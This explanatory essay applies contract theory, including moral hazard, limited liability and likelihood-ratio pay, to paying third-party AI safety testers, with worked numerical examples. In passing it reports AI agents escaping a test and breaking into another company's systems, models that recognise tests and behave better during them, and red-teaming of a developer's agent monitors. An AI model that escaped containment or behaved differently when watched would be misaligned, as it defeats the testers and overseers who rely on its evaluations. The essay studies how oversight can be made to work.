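# Limited liability and moral hazard in contracts for third-party AI safety testing

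## What can go wrong when someone is paid to test an AI system for dangers?

In third-party AI safety testing, a person or organisation from outside the company that built an AI system examines it for dangers and reports on it. The system might, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or deceive its users. The outside examiner is the *tester*. The *developer* builds the system and decides whether to release it. The *commissioning party* hires and pays the tester. This is often the developer, but it can be a customer, a regulator or an insurer. Members of the public are not parties to the contract, so people harmed by a dangerous system had no say in the choice of tester or the terms of its work.

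Paid testing for dangers has forerunners in older industries, such as the steam boiler inspections described in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). After a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers vehicles and medical devices. AI testers often have to work out first what form a danger might take, whereas boiler inspectors knew roughly what a fault looked like.

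The tester delivers a report rather than a product. In November 2026, for example, the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work will end in a public report. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text.

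A tester's report either contains a *finding*, which is a danger that the commissioning party can verify, or is a *pass*, which means the tester found no danger. The tester can support a finding by handing over the prompt or attack that exposed the danger, so that the developer can repeat it, but has no comparable evidence for a pass. A pass is a *miss* if the tester overlooked a danger that was present.

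### The kinds of outside testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. It uses "audit" for a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance about a company's claims or its compliance with standards.

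Most outside testing so far has been evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tester sends queries to a version of the model through a software interface, typically before release. OpenAI has supported such work since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outside teams examined in GPT-5, including the model's ability to deceive, plan laboratory work and carry out offensive hacking. Government institutes also test models. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with identifying safety problems that developers then addressed before release. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in early 2025 the US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute,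 also authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test on its behalf.

Audits with access to confidential material are newer. Brundage and colleagues count among the first METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In a broader exercise in early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported privately to each developer before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each developer approved what confidential information METR could disclose.

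Some testers now work inside the developer's offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first on-site assessors.

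Bounties, which come from software security, work differently because the company pays whoever reports a flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, said that software researchers had reporting channels and legal protections that were missing in general-purpose AI. A speaker from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, still told the workshop that its programmes had already made AI models safer.

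### Why effort is hard to see

Suppose two testers examine the same model. The first spends weeks designing attacks, reading thousands of transcripts and following up on anything odd. The second does only a desk check, reading the developer's documentation and running a set of published test questions overnight. If neither finds anything, both report a pass, and the second can describe its method as confidently as the first.

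The commissioning party can observe only part of the work. A developer can count queries through its interface and use door badge records to track hours on site, but these figures don't measure whether the tester asked good questions. Brundage and colleagues note that the effectiveness of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) depends on the skill of the people doing it. The parties also can't simply write "follow the standard procedure" into the contract. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), there is little consensus on protocols for outside assessments, their scope or how to disclose the results.

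Disclosure helps with the parts of a tester's work that can be counted, such as the time spent testing. Several testers have adopted AEF-1, a standard under which they publish the conditions they worked in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) drew on one such disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, so it narrowed its assessment. OpenAI had agreed to five days, and under the standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The shortage was due to OpenAI's timetable, so it isn't evidence that SecureBio was lazy, but without the disclosure readers could not have known how long the testing lasted.

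AI tools make the problem worse because they produce polished analysis with almost no human attention. In summer 2026, three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong. These investigators disclosed this voluntarily, but a tester that wanted to save effort could delegate in the same way and not mention it.

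Secrecy can also make a tester's conclusions hard to check. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes reports that state the facts behind their conclusions from reports whose conclusions rest on private facts that readers must take on trust. Those facts are sometimes the company's secrets, but in his classification of existing projects, tests for dangerous capabilities more often withhold the tester's own. There can be good reasons for both kinds of secrecy. METR published a heavily redacted analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details could help others go faster.

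Discovering that a tester missed a danger does not prove that the tester was careless. Careful testers also miss things, and the tester may have lacked access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's on-site assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has approved in advance. A tester that overlooked a danger under such terms could blame its limited access, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this.

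Brundage and colleagues judge that outside assessments receive a fraction of the effort that the most sophisticated internal teams apply. The field is young and has poor access, so this judgment does not show that any tester slacked. The concern about slacking is based on testers' incentives, and the relevant theory comes from economics.

### Moral hazard, hidden knowledge and bribery

*Moral hazard* arises when one party's effort affects another and the parties cannot observe that effort or write it into their contract. The term comes from insurance, where a fully insured person has less reason to guard against fire. In testing, careful work takes the tester time and effort but mostly benefits the developer and the public. The tester can therefore gain by *shirking*, which here means doing the desk check and charging for the investigation. It can do this without lying about what it saw,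 because it hardly looked and so saw nothing.

Hidden knowledge is a different problem because it exists before any work begins. A tester may know that its staff lack the skill for the job, or a developer may know of a flaw and keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues describe a version among developers in which careful companies pay for safety work while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost, so the market can end up favouring the less careful ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Whoever commissions the test can check a tester's record before hiring it or demand documents from the developer, but neither step makes a skilled tester work hard once it has the contract.

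A tester who has been bribed or captured finds the danger but conceals it, for money or to keep a client. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited. They write that the firm ignored signs of fraud.

The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make another harder to fix. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, calls for testers who work inside AI companies to refuse any reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings". The rule makes sense as a guard against bribery, since a developer could otherwise pay for favorable findings. But if a tester's pay never varies with what it finds, the contract gives it no financial reason to look for dangers, though professional pride and the hope of future work may still motivate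 it.

### Two senses of limited liability

If the party commissioning a test could collect a penalty of any size, it could counter moral hazard by heavily fining the tester whenever a danger the tester had failed to report came to light. *Limited liability*, a term with two meanings, restricts such fines.

In contract theory, limited liability usually means that the payment to the tester, *w*, cannot fall below zero in any outcome (*w* ≥ 0). The commissioning party can withhold the whole fee but cannot demand further money from the tester. The rule fits a tester that has no savings to lose, or one that would refuse any contract under which it might end up owing money.

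In law and business, limited liability means a cap on losses. Shareholders in a limited company can generally lose only what they invested, and the company can pay damages only out of what it owns. A party that owns less than the damages a court could order is *judgment-proof*, and the excess does not deter it. If a testing firm with $300,000 in assets passes a model that goes on to do $50 million of harm, the firm can lose only $300,000, so the threat of the remaining $49.7 million does not make it more careful. This example is plausible, since Koivula and Tlaie describe many assessor organisations as relatively small. Developers' losses are capped too, because a model could do more harm than its developer could pay for.

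The two senses of limited liability are related. If the tester owns assets worth *A* and the commissioning party can claim all of them, the lowest possible payment is −*A*. Non-negative pay is the special case in which *A* is zero. But a floor on pay only limits how much the commissioning party can penalize the tester under their contract, while a shortage of assets also limits what an injured member of the public can recover.

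### A running example

A small numerical example makes these ideas exact. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate the risk of any real model.

A model has a dangerous flaw with probability 0.2. The tester can work or shirk. Working costs the tester $100,000 and finds an existing flaw with probability 0.8. Shirking costs nothing and finds an existing flaw with probability 0.1. The tester never reports a flaw that doesn't exist. The overall probability of a finding is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the tester works and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if the tester shirks.

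| Outcome | Tester works | Tester shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: the flaw exists and the tester reports it | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Miss: the flaw exists and the tester gives a pass | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Pass on a model without the flaw | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The figure of 0.8 for careful work may be too high. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results hold outside a test's specific settings, and other researchers worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. The problem would have the same structure with a lower figure, though the calculations would change.

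A tester who works gives a pass with probability 0.84, and one who shirks does so with probability 0.98. If the commissioning party initially thinks work and shirking equally likely, a pass should lower its estimate of the chance of work only slightly, from 50 to about 46 per cent. Repeated tests help, but slowly. A tester who works would pass ten unrelated models in a row about 17 per cent of the time, so even that record would not prove shirking. If a model has no flaw, a pass is equally likely whether the tester works or shirks, so it gives no information about effort.

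The tester's effort still matters a good deal to anyone who relies on the result. If a tester who does the work passes the model, the probability that the model has the flaw falls from 20 per cent to about 4.8 per cent (0.04 divided by 0.84). The work also cuts the probability of a miss by 0.14. If the developer can repair any flaw it learns of at no cost, the work is worth its $100,000 price whenever a miss would do more than about $714,000 of harm ($100,000 divided by 0.14).

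Suppose the commissioning party pays the tester a flat fee of $150,000, whatever the result. The tester keeps $50,000 if it does the work and the full $150,000 if it shirks. Raising the fee does not help, because the tester collects the increase either way and shirking stays $100,000 more profitable. A tester that cares only about money will do the desk check, and the commissioning party will most likely pay $150,000 for a pass that lowers the probability of a flaw from 20 per cent to about 18.

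## How much more does honest effort cost when the tester cannot be fined?

Under a flat fee, the tester earns the same for a desk check as for an investigation, so the commissioning party has to tie part of the tester's pay to what it later observes. In the running example, careful testing costs the tester $100,000. A commissioning party that could fine the tester would get careful work for $100,000 on average. If it can only withhold money, it has to spend about $14,000 more if it pays for findings, or about $586,000 more if it pays a fee that the tester forfeits after a miss.

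These figures rest on the generous assumption that every miss is eventually discovered, so the commissioning party can tell a miss from a correct pass. The tester is also assumed for now to be *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about expected money.

### The contract with fines

A two-payment contract pays the tester *g* after a good outcome and *b* after a bad one. The good outcome has probability *p*₁ if the tester works and a lower probability *p*₀ if it shirks. Work costs the tester *c*.

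The tester will work only if working pays at least as well as shirking:

*p*₁*g* + (1 − *p*₁)*b* − *c* ≥ *p*₀*g* + (1 − *p*₀)*b*

This is the incentive constraint, and it simplifies to a condition on the gap between the two payments:

*g* − *b* ≥ *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The tester must also prefer the job to no job. If it would earn nothing elsewhere, this participation constraint is:

*p*₁*g* + (1 − *p*₁)*b* − *c* ≥ 0

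Only the gap matters for incentives. The commissioning party can therefore set a wide enough gap and then lower both payments together until the tester barely accepts. At that point the tester's expected pay is exactly *c*. With the smallest gap that works, both constraints *bind* (they hold with equality), and the payments are:

*g* = *c*(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)  and  *b* = −*c p*₀ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

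The payment after the bad outcome is negative, so it is a fine.

In the running example, the commissioning party could apply this formula by treating a finding as the good outcome, with probability 0.16 if the tester works and 0.02 if it does not. The tester would then receive $700,000 for a finding and pay about $14,300 for a pass. Alternatively, the commissioning party could treat the absence of a miss as the good outcome, with probabilities 0.96 and 0.82. The tester would then receive about $128,600 if no miss came to light and pay about $585,700 if one did. Either way, a tester that works receives $100,000 on average.

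The result is general, as Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) show with a short proof by contradiction in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*. If the agent (here the tester) expected to earn more than its costs, the principal (the commissioning party) could cut every payment by the same small amount. The agent would still accept the contract and still prefer to work, so the original contract can't have been the cheapest.

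The commissioning party pays only what careful work costs the tester, so it will want careful work whenever that work is worth more than $100,000. Economists call this outcome the *first best*, meaning the effort that produces the largest total gain after subtracting the cost of effort, whoever receives the gain.

One way to reach the first best is to "sell the project" to the tester. Sappington writes this contract as *S*(*x*) = *x* − *k* in *Limited Liability Contracts*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 1983. The agent pays a fixed sum *k* and keeps the whole value *x* of what it produces. For a tester, that would mean bearing the harm from its own misses. Suppose a miss does $10 million of harm, the commissioning party pays a fee of $500,000, and the tester covers the damage from any miss. A tester that works expects to pay out $400,000 and spends $100,000 on the work,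 so it breaks even. A shirker expects to pay out $1.8 million. A tester that bears all the harm has every reason to choose the right amount of work itself, so the commissioning party doesn't need to decide that, but it does need a tester that can pay $10 million.

Economists knew this benchmark by the 1970s. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent's actions, since a suitable contract solves the problem without it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, assumed a risk-averse agent because a risk-neutral one would have left no moral hazard to study. Models of limited liability instead assume a risk-neutral agent who cannot be fined.

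### Pay that cannot fall below zero

Now suppose that neither payment can be negative. The gap between them still has to be at least *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀), so the cheapest contract pays nothing after the bad outcome and the whole gap after the good one. The tester's expected pay is *p*₁*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀), which exceeds its cost by:

rent = *c p*₀ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Only the incentive constraint binds. The tester would take the job for less pay, but would then shirk.

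The rent equals *p*₀ times the bonus, which is what a tester who shirks could expect to collect by luck. It also equals the fine in the contract with fines, because the commissioning party must raise both payments by that amount to bring the lower one up to zero, and the tester keeps the increase.

| Contract | Pay after a finding | Pay after a correct pass | Pay after a miss | Expected pay for working | Rent |
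|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for findings, with fines | $700,000 | −$14,286 | −$14,286 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Fine for misses | $128,571 | $128,571 | −$585,714 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Reward for findings, no fines | $714,286 | $0 | $0 | $114,286 | $14,286 |
| Fee forfeited after a miss | $714,286 | $714,286 | $0 | $685,714 | $585,714 |

The two contracts without fines put the same $714,286 at stake, and the tester gains the same amount from working rather than shirking under either. However, a shirker collects the reward for a finding only 2 per cent of the time but keeps the forfeitable fee 82 per cent of the time, because most models have no flaw to miss. The commissioning party pays the forfeitable fee for every correct pass, which happens 80 per cent of the time, and this accounts for the entire difference in cost between the two contracts (0.80 × $714,286, or about $571,000).

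### Why the choice of outcome matters so much

An outcome's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the outcome if the tester works divided by its probability if the tester shirks. For a finding the ratio is 0.16 / 0.02 = 8. For the absence of a miss it is 0.96 / 0.82, or about 1.17. Writing the ratio as *L*, the rent formula becomes:

rent = *c* / (*L* − 1)

A ratio of 8 gives $100,000 / 7, and a ratio close to 1 gives a very large number.

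Suppose the commissioning party wants to raise the expected pay of a tester that works by one dollar. If it adds the money to the payment for findings, a shirker's expected pay rises by 12.5 cents, so the incentive to work grows by 87.5 cents. If it adds the money to the payment for correct passes, a shirker's expected pay rises by the full dollar and the incentive doesn't change. Balmaceda and colleagues prove that with two levels of effort and any number of outcomes, the cheapest contract without fines puts the whole bonus on the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. A miss is also strong evidence of shirking, since a shirker is 4.5 times as likely to produce one. But a contract that pays only for findings already pays nothing after a miss, and without fines the commissioning party can't pay less than that.

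The rent from paying for findings doesn't depend on how common flaws are, because a rarer flaw lowers the chance of a finding by the same proportion for careful testing and for the desk check. If only one model in a hundred had the flaw, the reward for a finding would have to rise to about $14.3 million, but the tester would collect it so seldom that the rent would stay at about $14,300. A forfeitable fee would also have to be about $14.3 million, but a careful tester would keep it more than 99 per cent of the time. Paying for findings becomes more expensive when the desk check catches more flaws. If it caught 40 per cent of flaws instead of 10, the rent would rise to $100,000 and the expected cost of careful testing from about $114,000 to $200,000.

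Nobody knows these probabilities precisely for a real AI test, so a commissioning party would probably set the bonus higher than the formula requires. With a $1 million bonus, the tester would still work if its effort raised the chance of a finding by only 0.10. If the true increase is 0.14, this safety margin adds about $46,000 to the expected cost of rewarding findings, compared with about $274,000 for the same margin on a forfeitable fee.

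The rent is also a smaller problem if the tester already expects to make a profit. Suppose a tester turns down any job with an expected profit below $50,000. The commissioning party could offer $714,286 for a finding plus a fixed fee of about $35,700, which would give the tester an expected profit of $50,000. It would have to leave the tester that much even if it could watch every hour of work, so the ban on fines costs it nothing. Under a forfeitable fee, the ban would still cost a great deal, because the rent is $586,000, far more than the $50,000 the tester requires. A tester with assets of its own could agree to some fines, and under the reward for findings, a fine of only about $14,300 would eliminate the rent.

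Pooling several jobs can shrink the rent further. Suppose one tester examines two unrelated models and is paid only if it finds a flaw in both. A tester that shirks on both would succeed with probability 0.0004, while one that works on both would succeed with probability 0.0256. The total rent falls from about $28,600 under two separate contracts to about $3,200. But the bonus would have to be about $7.9 million, and even a careful tester would collect it less than 3 per cent of the time. The tests would also have to run at the same time, because a tester that found nothing in the first model would have no reason to look hard at the second.

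### Less effort than the work is worth

The rent goes to the tester, so it isn't itself a loss to society. Society loses when the rent leads the commissioning party to accept a desk check even though careful testing would be worth its cost. Suppose the commissioning party bears the harm from any miss. Careful work is then worth its cost if a miss would do more than about $714,000 of harm. A commissioning party that rewards findings has to pay $114,286 for careful work, so it will want it only if the harm exceeds about $816,000. With a forfeitable fee, the threshold is about $4.9 million.

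The distortion can be larger when the tester chooses among many levels of effort. Let *p* now be the probability of a finding, which the tester can raise continuously from 0.02. Suppose the cost of effort, *C*(*p*), rises with the square of the increase and reaches $100,000 at 0.16. Suppose also that each finding averts harm *H* of about $1.43 million. The total gain is largest where another small increase in *p* costs exactly as much as the harm it averts:

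*H* = *C*′(*p*)

With these numbers, that happens at *p* = 0.16. A tester that receives a bonus for findings will raise *p* until its marginal cost equals the bonus, so the bonus has to be *C*′(*p*) and the expected payment is *p C*′(*p*). The commissioning party therefore stops where:

*H* = *C*′(*p*) + *p C*″(*p*)

The extra term arises because a commissioning party that raises the bonus to get more findings must pay the higher bonus for every finding, including those that less effort would have produced. *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) compares the principal to a monopsonist, a sole buyer that buys too little because each additional unit raises the price of all the others.

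In the example, the commissioning party chooses *p* = 0.08. It offers about $612,000 for a finding, pays about $49,000 on average and has a net gain of about $37,000. The tester finds 40 per cent of existing flaws instead of 80 per cent. To get the efficient amount of work, the commissioning party would have to offer about $1.43 million for a finding and pay about $229,000 on average, which is more than the $200,000 of expected harm the work averts.

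Sappington found a similar distortion when the agent learns how hard the job is only after signing the contract. In his numerical example, easy and hard conditions are equally likely, and the efficient output is 2 in easy conditions and 1/2 in hard ones. Because the agent can't be penalised for walking away, its pay must cover its costs in both cases. In easy conditions, it can also pretend they are hard, produce 1/2 at a lower cost and keep the difference. To prevent this, the principal has to leave it a rent of 3/16. The principal does better by asking for only 2/7 in hard conditions, which makes pretending less profitable and cuts the rent to 3/49. A commissioning party in this position would accept less than the efficient amount of work on models that turn out to be hard to test.

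Balmaceda and colleagues measure such losses by dividing the total gain at the first best by the total gain under the contract the principal chooses. Their 2010 paper shows that this ratio can't exceed the number of effort levels, and constructs cases that come arbitrarily close to that limit. In one case, the agent has five levels of effort and each step up makes success far more likely. The total gain rises almost in proportion to effort, but the agent would capture nearly all of the increase as rent, so the principal prefers the lowest level and about four fifths of the possible gain is lost. The 2016 paper adds a bound that doesn't depend on the number of levels. If the best outcome is *r* times as likely under the highest effort as under the lowest, the ratio is at most 1 + ln *r*. With *r* = 8, as for findings in the running example, this bound is about 3.1.

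These bounds may not apply to AI testing. They assume that even the worst outcome is worth at least as much to the principal as the lowest wage. A missed danger could easily break this assumption by costing a developer more than it earned from releasing the model. The 2010 paper shows that the loss can then be unlimited. In its example, the principal doesn't hire the agent at all, although the job is worth doing.

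### Paying for amounts

A tester's results could also be measured as an amount, such as the total value of the flaws it reports. If larger amounts are always better evidence of effort, the likelihood-ratio argument implies a contract that pays a bonus only for the largest possible amount. The 2016 paper acknowledges that this is implausible. If the amount can vary continuously, the contract would promise an infinite bonus for an event with zero probability.

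Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, obtained a more realistic contract by adding a *monotonicity condition*, under which the principal's own net return must never fall when the result improves. The best contract then resembles debt. The agent gets nothing until the result reaches a threshold *r*, and keeps every dollar above it:

*w* = max(*x* − *r*, 0)

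An entrepreneur with a loan is in this position, because the lender takes the first *r* dollars of earnings and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. A tester with a threshold of $2 million would earn nothing for reporting flaws worth $1.9 million, but would earn $500,000 for reporting flaws worth $2.5 million.

Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, explain why the condition is reasonable. If an investor's return fell when profits rose, the investor could gain by sabotaging the firm. The entrepreneur could also borrow money in secret to make profits look higher and trigger a bonus. Similarly, suppose a testing contract paid a lump sum of $700,000 once the reported flaws were worth $2 million. A developer close to that point could save $700,000 by disputing one small flaw, and the tester could collect it by buying a flaw from another researcher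 for $50,000 and presenting it as its own. Under a debt-like contract, a dollar of disputed or purchased value changes the tester's pay by at most a dollar, so neither trick is worth much.

Debt-like pay also performs well in settings that Innes did not consider. In Dewatripont and colleagues' model, the investor can see how hard the entrepreneur works but can't prove it in court, and the two can renegotiate before the results come in. Debt still gives the strongest incentives of any contract the model allows. A developer that can watch an on-site tester but couldn't prove that it was idle is in much the same position as that investor. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, consider agents with private information about their costs and chances of success. Under certain conditions, the principal does best to offer everyone the same debt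 contract. A commissioning party that couldn't tell skilled testers from unskilled ones would then gain nothing by offering them a choice of contracts.

Debt isn't always the best form, however. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, treat the result Π as a product of effort *a* and luck *θ*, and ask at which levels of luck the agent's pay should rise with the result. Their answer depends on what they call the critical ratio:

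*ρ* = [*f*(*θ*) / (1 − *F*(*θ*))] × [(∂Π/∂*a*) / (∂Π/∂*θ*)]

Here *f*(*θ*) is the probability density of a given level of luck, and 1 − *F*(*θ*) is the probability of better luck. If pay rises more steeply at one level of luck, the incentive strengthens only around that level, but the agent also collects the higher pay whenever its luck is better. The critical ratio compares the incentive gained with the pay given away. The agent should keep every extra dollar where the ratio is high and none where it is low.

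If the critical ratio rises with luck, the best contract is debt. If it falls, the best contract is a capped bonus, under which the agent keeps everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it. If it is constant, paying the agent a fixed share of the result does as well as any other contract. When effort multiplies the effect of luck, for example, many common distributions of luck lead to debt, but the ratio is constant under a Pareto distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. If the value of AI flaws followed that pattern, a commissioning party could pay its tester a simple percentage without losing anything. These results apply to agents whose effort adds to output, whereas a tester's effort adds to what the commissioning party knows.

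### Pay as a statistical test

When a commissioning party uses a tester's record to judge whether the tester worked, it is doing something close to a statistical test. Two papers from 2026 make this connection exact.

Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, study someone paid to run a system such as a power grid, who can choose a demanding control method or an easy one. The principal sees only noisy measurements of how the system behaves. Jeong and colleagues restrict the contract to two payments and show that the best such contract uses a likelihood-ratio test. The principal pays the higher amount if the measurements are sufficiently more probable under the demanding method than under the easy one. *p*₀ is the test's false-positive rate, the chance that someone who used the easy method passes, and *p*₁ is its power, the chance that someone who used the demanding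 method passes. If the contract allows fines, both constraints bind. If it forbids them, the lower payment is zero and only the incentive constraint binds. A commissioning party can therefore also use the rent formula to calculate how much it would gain from a better test of effort.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies an AI provider that may secretly send a client's requests to a cheaper model. A testing firm that passes its work to an AI agent without telling the client is doing something similar. The paper minimises the budget, meaning the most the client might have to pay, instead of expected pay. For a contract of fixed length, the minimum budget is the extra cost of honest service divided by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under honest service and its probability under dishonest service.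 The client pays the full budget whenever the record is at least as likely under honest service as under dishonest service.

In the running example the distance is 0.14, so the budget is $714,286. Applied literally, the rule makes the commissioning party pay for correct passes too, because they are equally likely whether the tester works or shirks. This produces the contract in which the tester forfeits the fee after a miss. Paying only for findings requires the same budget but costs about $571,000 less on average, a difference the commissioning party would overlook if it compared only the largest possible payments.

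The paper's main concern is that clients can leave at any time. Suppose a provider gets paid only if every task succeeds, which is the cheapest contract on average when the number of tasks is fixed. If the client leaves after the first failure, the provider never earns anything, so it has no reason to use the better model. Paying for each success also fails if the client leaves after the first one, because the provider receives a single payment however long it took and may prefer a cheap model that needs more attempts. On one set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. A provider would therefore earn more by using Sonnet if the client leaves after the first success.

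Velasevic and colleagues solve this by applying their likelihood test to whatever record exists when the client leaves, with a budget large enough for the least favourable exit rule. A developer that hires the same tester for each new model, and can drop it after any of them, would need this kind of contract. Velasevic and colleagues also propose a version for clients that don't know the probabilities. The provider promises an average level of quality, and the client keeps a running score that rises when results fall short of this. If the provider keeps its promise, the client can limit the chance of wrongly refusing payment to any level it chooses, no matter when it leaves. A contract is certain to deter only the alternative the client designed it to deter, though it may deter others. On the same coding tasks, a contract designed to stop a provider from substituting Claude 3.7 Sonnet also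 deterred it from substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard. In a simulated example, however, a contract that deterred the use of one cheap model did not always deter the use of another that was less accurate and more expensive.

### Testers who dislike risk

Risk aversion also makes honest effort cost more than *c*, but for a different reason. The commissioning party can still set fines that leave a risk-averse tester barely willing to accept the job, so the tester earns no rent. The extra cost compensates the tester for the uncertainty in its pay. Holmstrom studied this problem.

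The difference can reverse the ranking of the contracts. Suppose that *x* million dollars gives the tester a utility of 1 − *e*^(−*x*), so that a loss changes its utility more than an equal gain does, and that working lowers its utility by 0.1. If the commissioning party could observe effort, it would pay a flat fee of about $105,000. When it can't, the expected cost of getting the tester to work is as follows.

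| Contract | Fines possible | No fines |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for findings | $181,000 | $200,000 |
| Penalty for misses | $114,000 | $1,203,000 |

With fines, penalising misses is cheaper. When the tester works, a miss occurs only 4 per cent of the time, so its pay is nearly certain, whereas a reward for findings makes its income depend on whether the model has a flaw. Without fines, penalising misses means paying a large fee almost every time, and rewarding findings costs about a sixth as much. The second column applies to a tester that has nothing to lose, and there the cheaper contract is the reward for findings. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks on-site testers to refuse this kind of pay.

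## Should testers be paid for finding dangers or for giving a pass?

In the running example, paying for findings is the cheapest contract for a tester with nothing to lose, partly because the tester never reports a flaw that doesn't exist, so more careful work can only produce more findings. Many real tests can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores above a threshold on a set of biology questions. A careless tester might prompt the model badly and miss what it can do, or leave faulty questions in the set and flag a harmless model. More careful work would turn some passes into warnings and some warnings into passes, so it isn't obvious which result the commissioning party should reward.

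Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, study a client who hires an expert (a home inspector, in their main example) to examine something before deciding whether to buy it. They find that the client should sometimes pay only for good news and sometimes only for bad news, depending on how likely the house is to be sound.

### Rewarding bad news

In their model, both parties are risk-neutral and the expert's wage cannot be negative. In the AI case, the expert is the tester, and the commissioning party decides whether to release an AI model that is safe with probability *γ*. Release brings a gain if the AI model is safe and a loss if it is dangerous. The tester chooses a level of effort *e*, which the commissioning party can't observe. The test then produces either a pass or a warning, which both parties see. The tester therefore can't lie about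 the result, but it can make the result less reliable by working less.

Pay can depend on the test result and on the release decision, but not on whether the model was really safe. Chade and Kovrijnykh defend this restriction with the example of a bad roof, which may leak only in a long, heavy rain, years after the inspection.

Effort changes the probability of a pass as follows:

Pr(pass | safe) = *α* + *β*ₕ*η*(*e*)

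Pr(pass | dangerous) = *α* − *β*ₗ*η*(*e*)

If the tester makes no effort, *η* is zero and the tester passes safe and dangerous models at the same rate, *α*, so the result is uninformative. Effort raises *η*. The number *β*ₕ measures how much effort helps the tester clear safe models, and *β*ₗ measures how much it helps the tester catch dangerous ones.

The commissioning party doesn't know which models are safe, so a pass or a warning is evidence of effort only if effort changes the overall pass rate:

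*π*(*e*) = *α* + [*γβ*ₕ − (1 − *γ*)*β*ₗ] *η*(*e*)

Effort raises this rate by clearing safe models and lowers it by catching dangerous ones. The two effects cancel when the probability that the model is safe equals:

*γ̂* = *β*ₗ / (*β*ₗ + *β*ₕ)

If safe models are common enough that a tester that works gives more passes than one that shirks, the best contract pays only for passes. If safe models are less common, it pays only for warnings, which Chade and Kovrijnykh call "rewarding for bad news".

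If 50 of 100 models are safe, a tester that flips a coin for each model passes about 50, and a perfect tester also passes 50. About 25 of the coin-flipper's passes are dangerous models and none of the perfect tester's are, but the commissioning party can't tell the two testers apart by their pass rates. If 80 of the models were safe, the perfect tester would pass 80 and the coin-flipper still about 50, so paying for passes would favour the perfect tester. If only 20 were safe, the perfect tester would give 80 warnings and the coin-flipper about 50, so the commissioning party should pay for warnings.

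Near the threshold, effort changes the pass rate so little that rewarding it becomes very expensive. Suppose careful work costs $100,000 and makes the test right 90 per cent of the time, for both safe and dangerous models, while a tester that shirks flips a coin.

| Share of models that are safe | Result to reward | Reward needed | Expected pay for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Warning | $417,000 | $308,000 |
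| 40% | Warning | $1.25 million | $725,000 |
| 49% | Warning | $12.5 million | $6.35 million |
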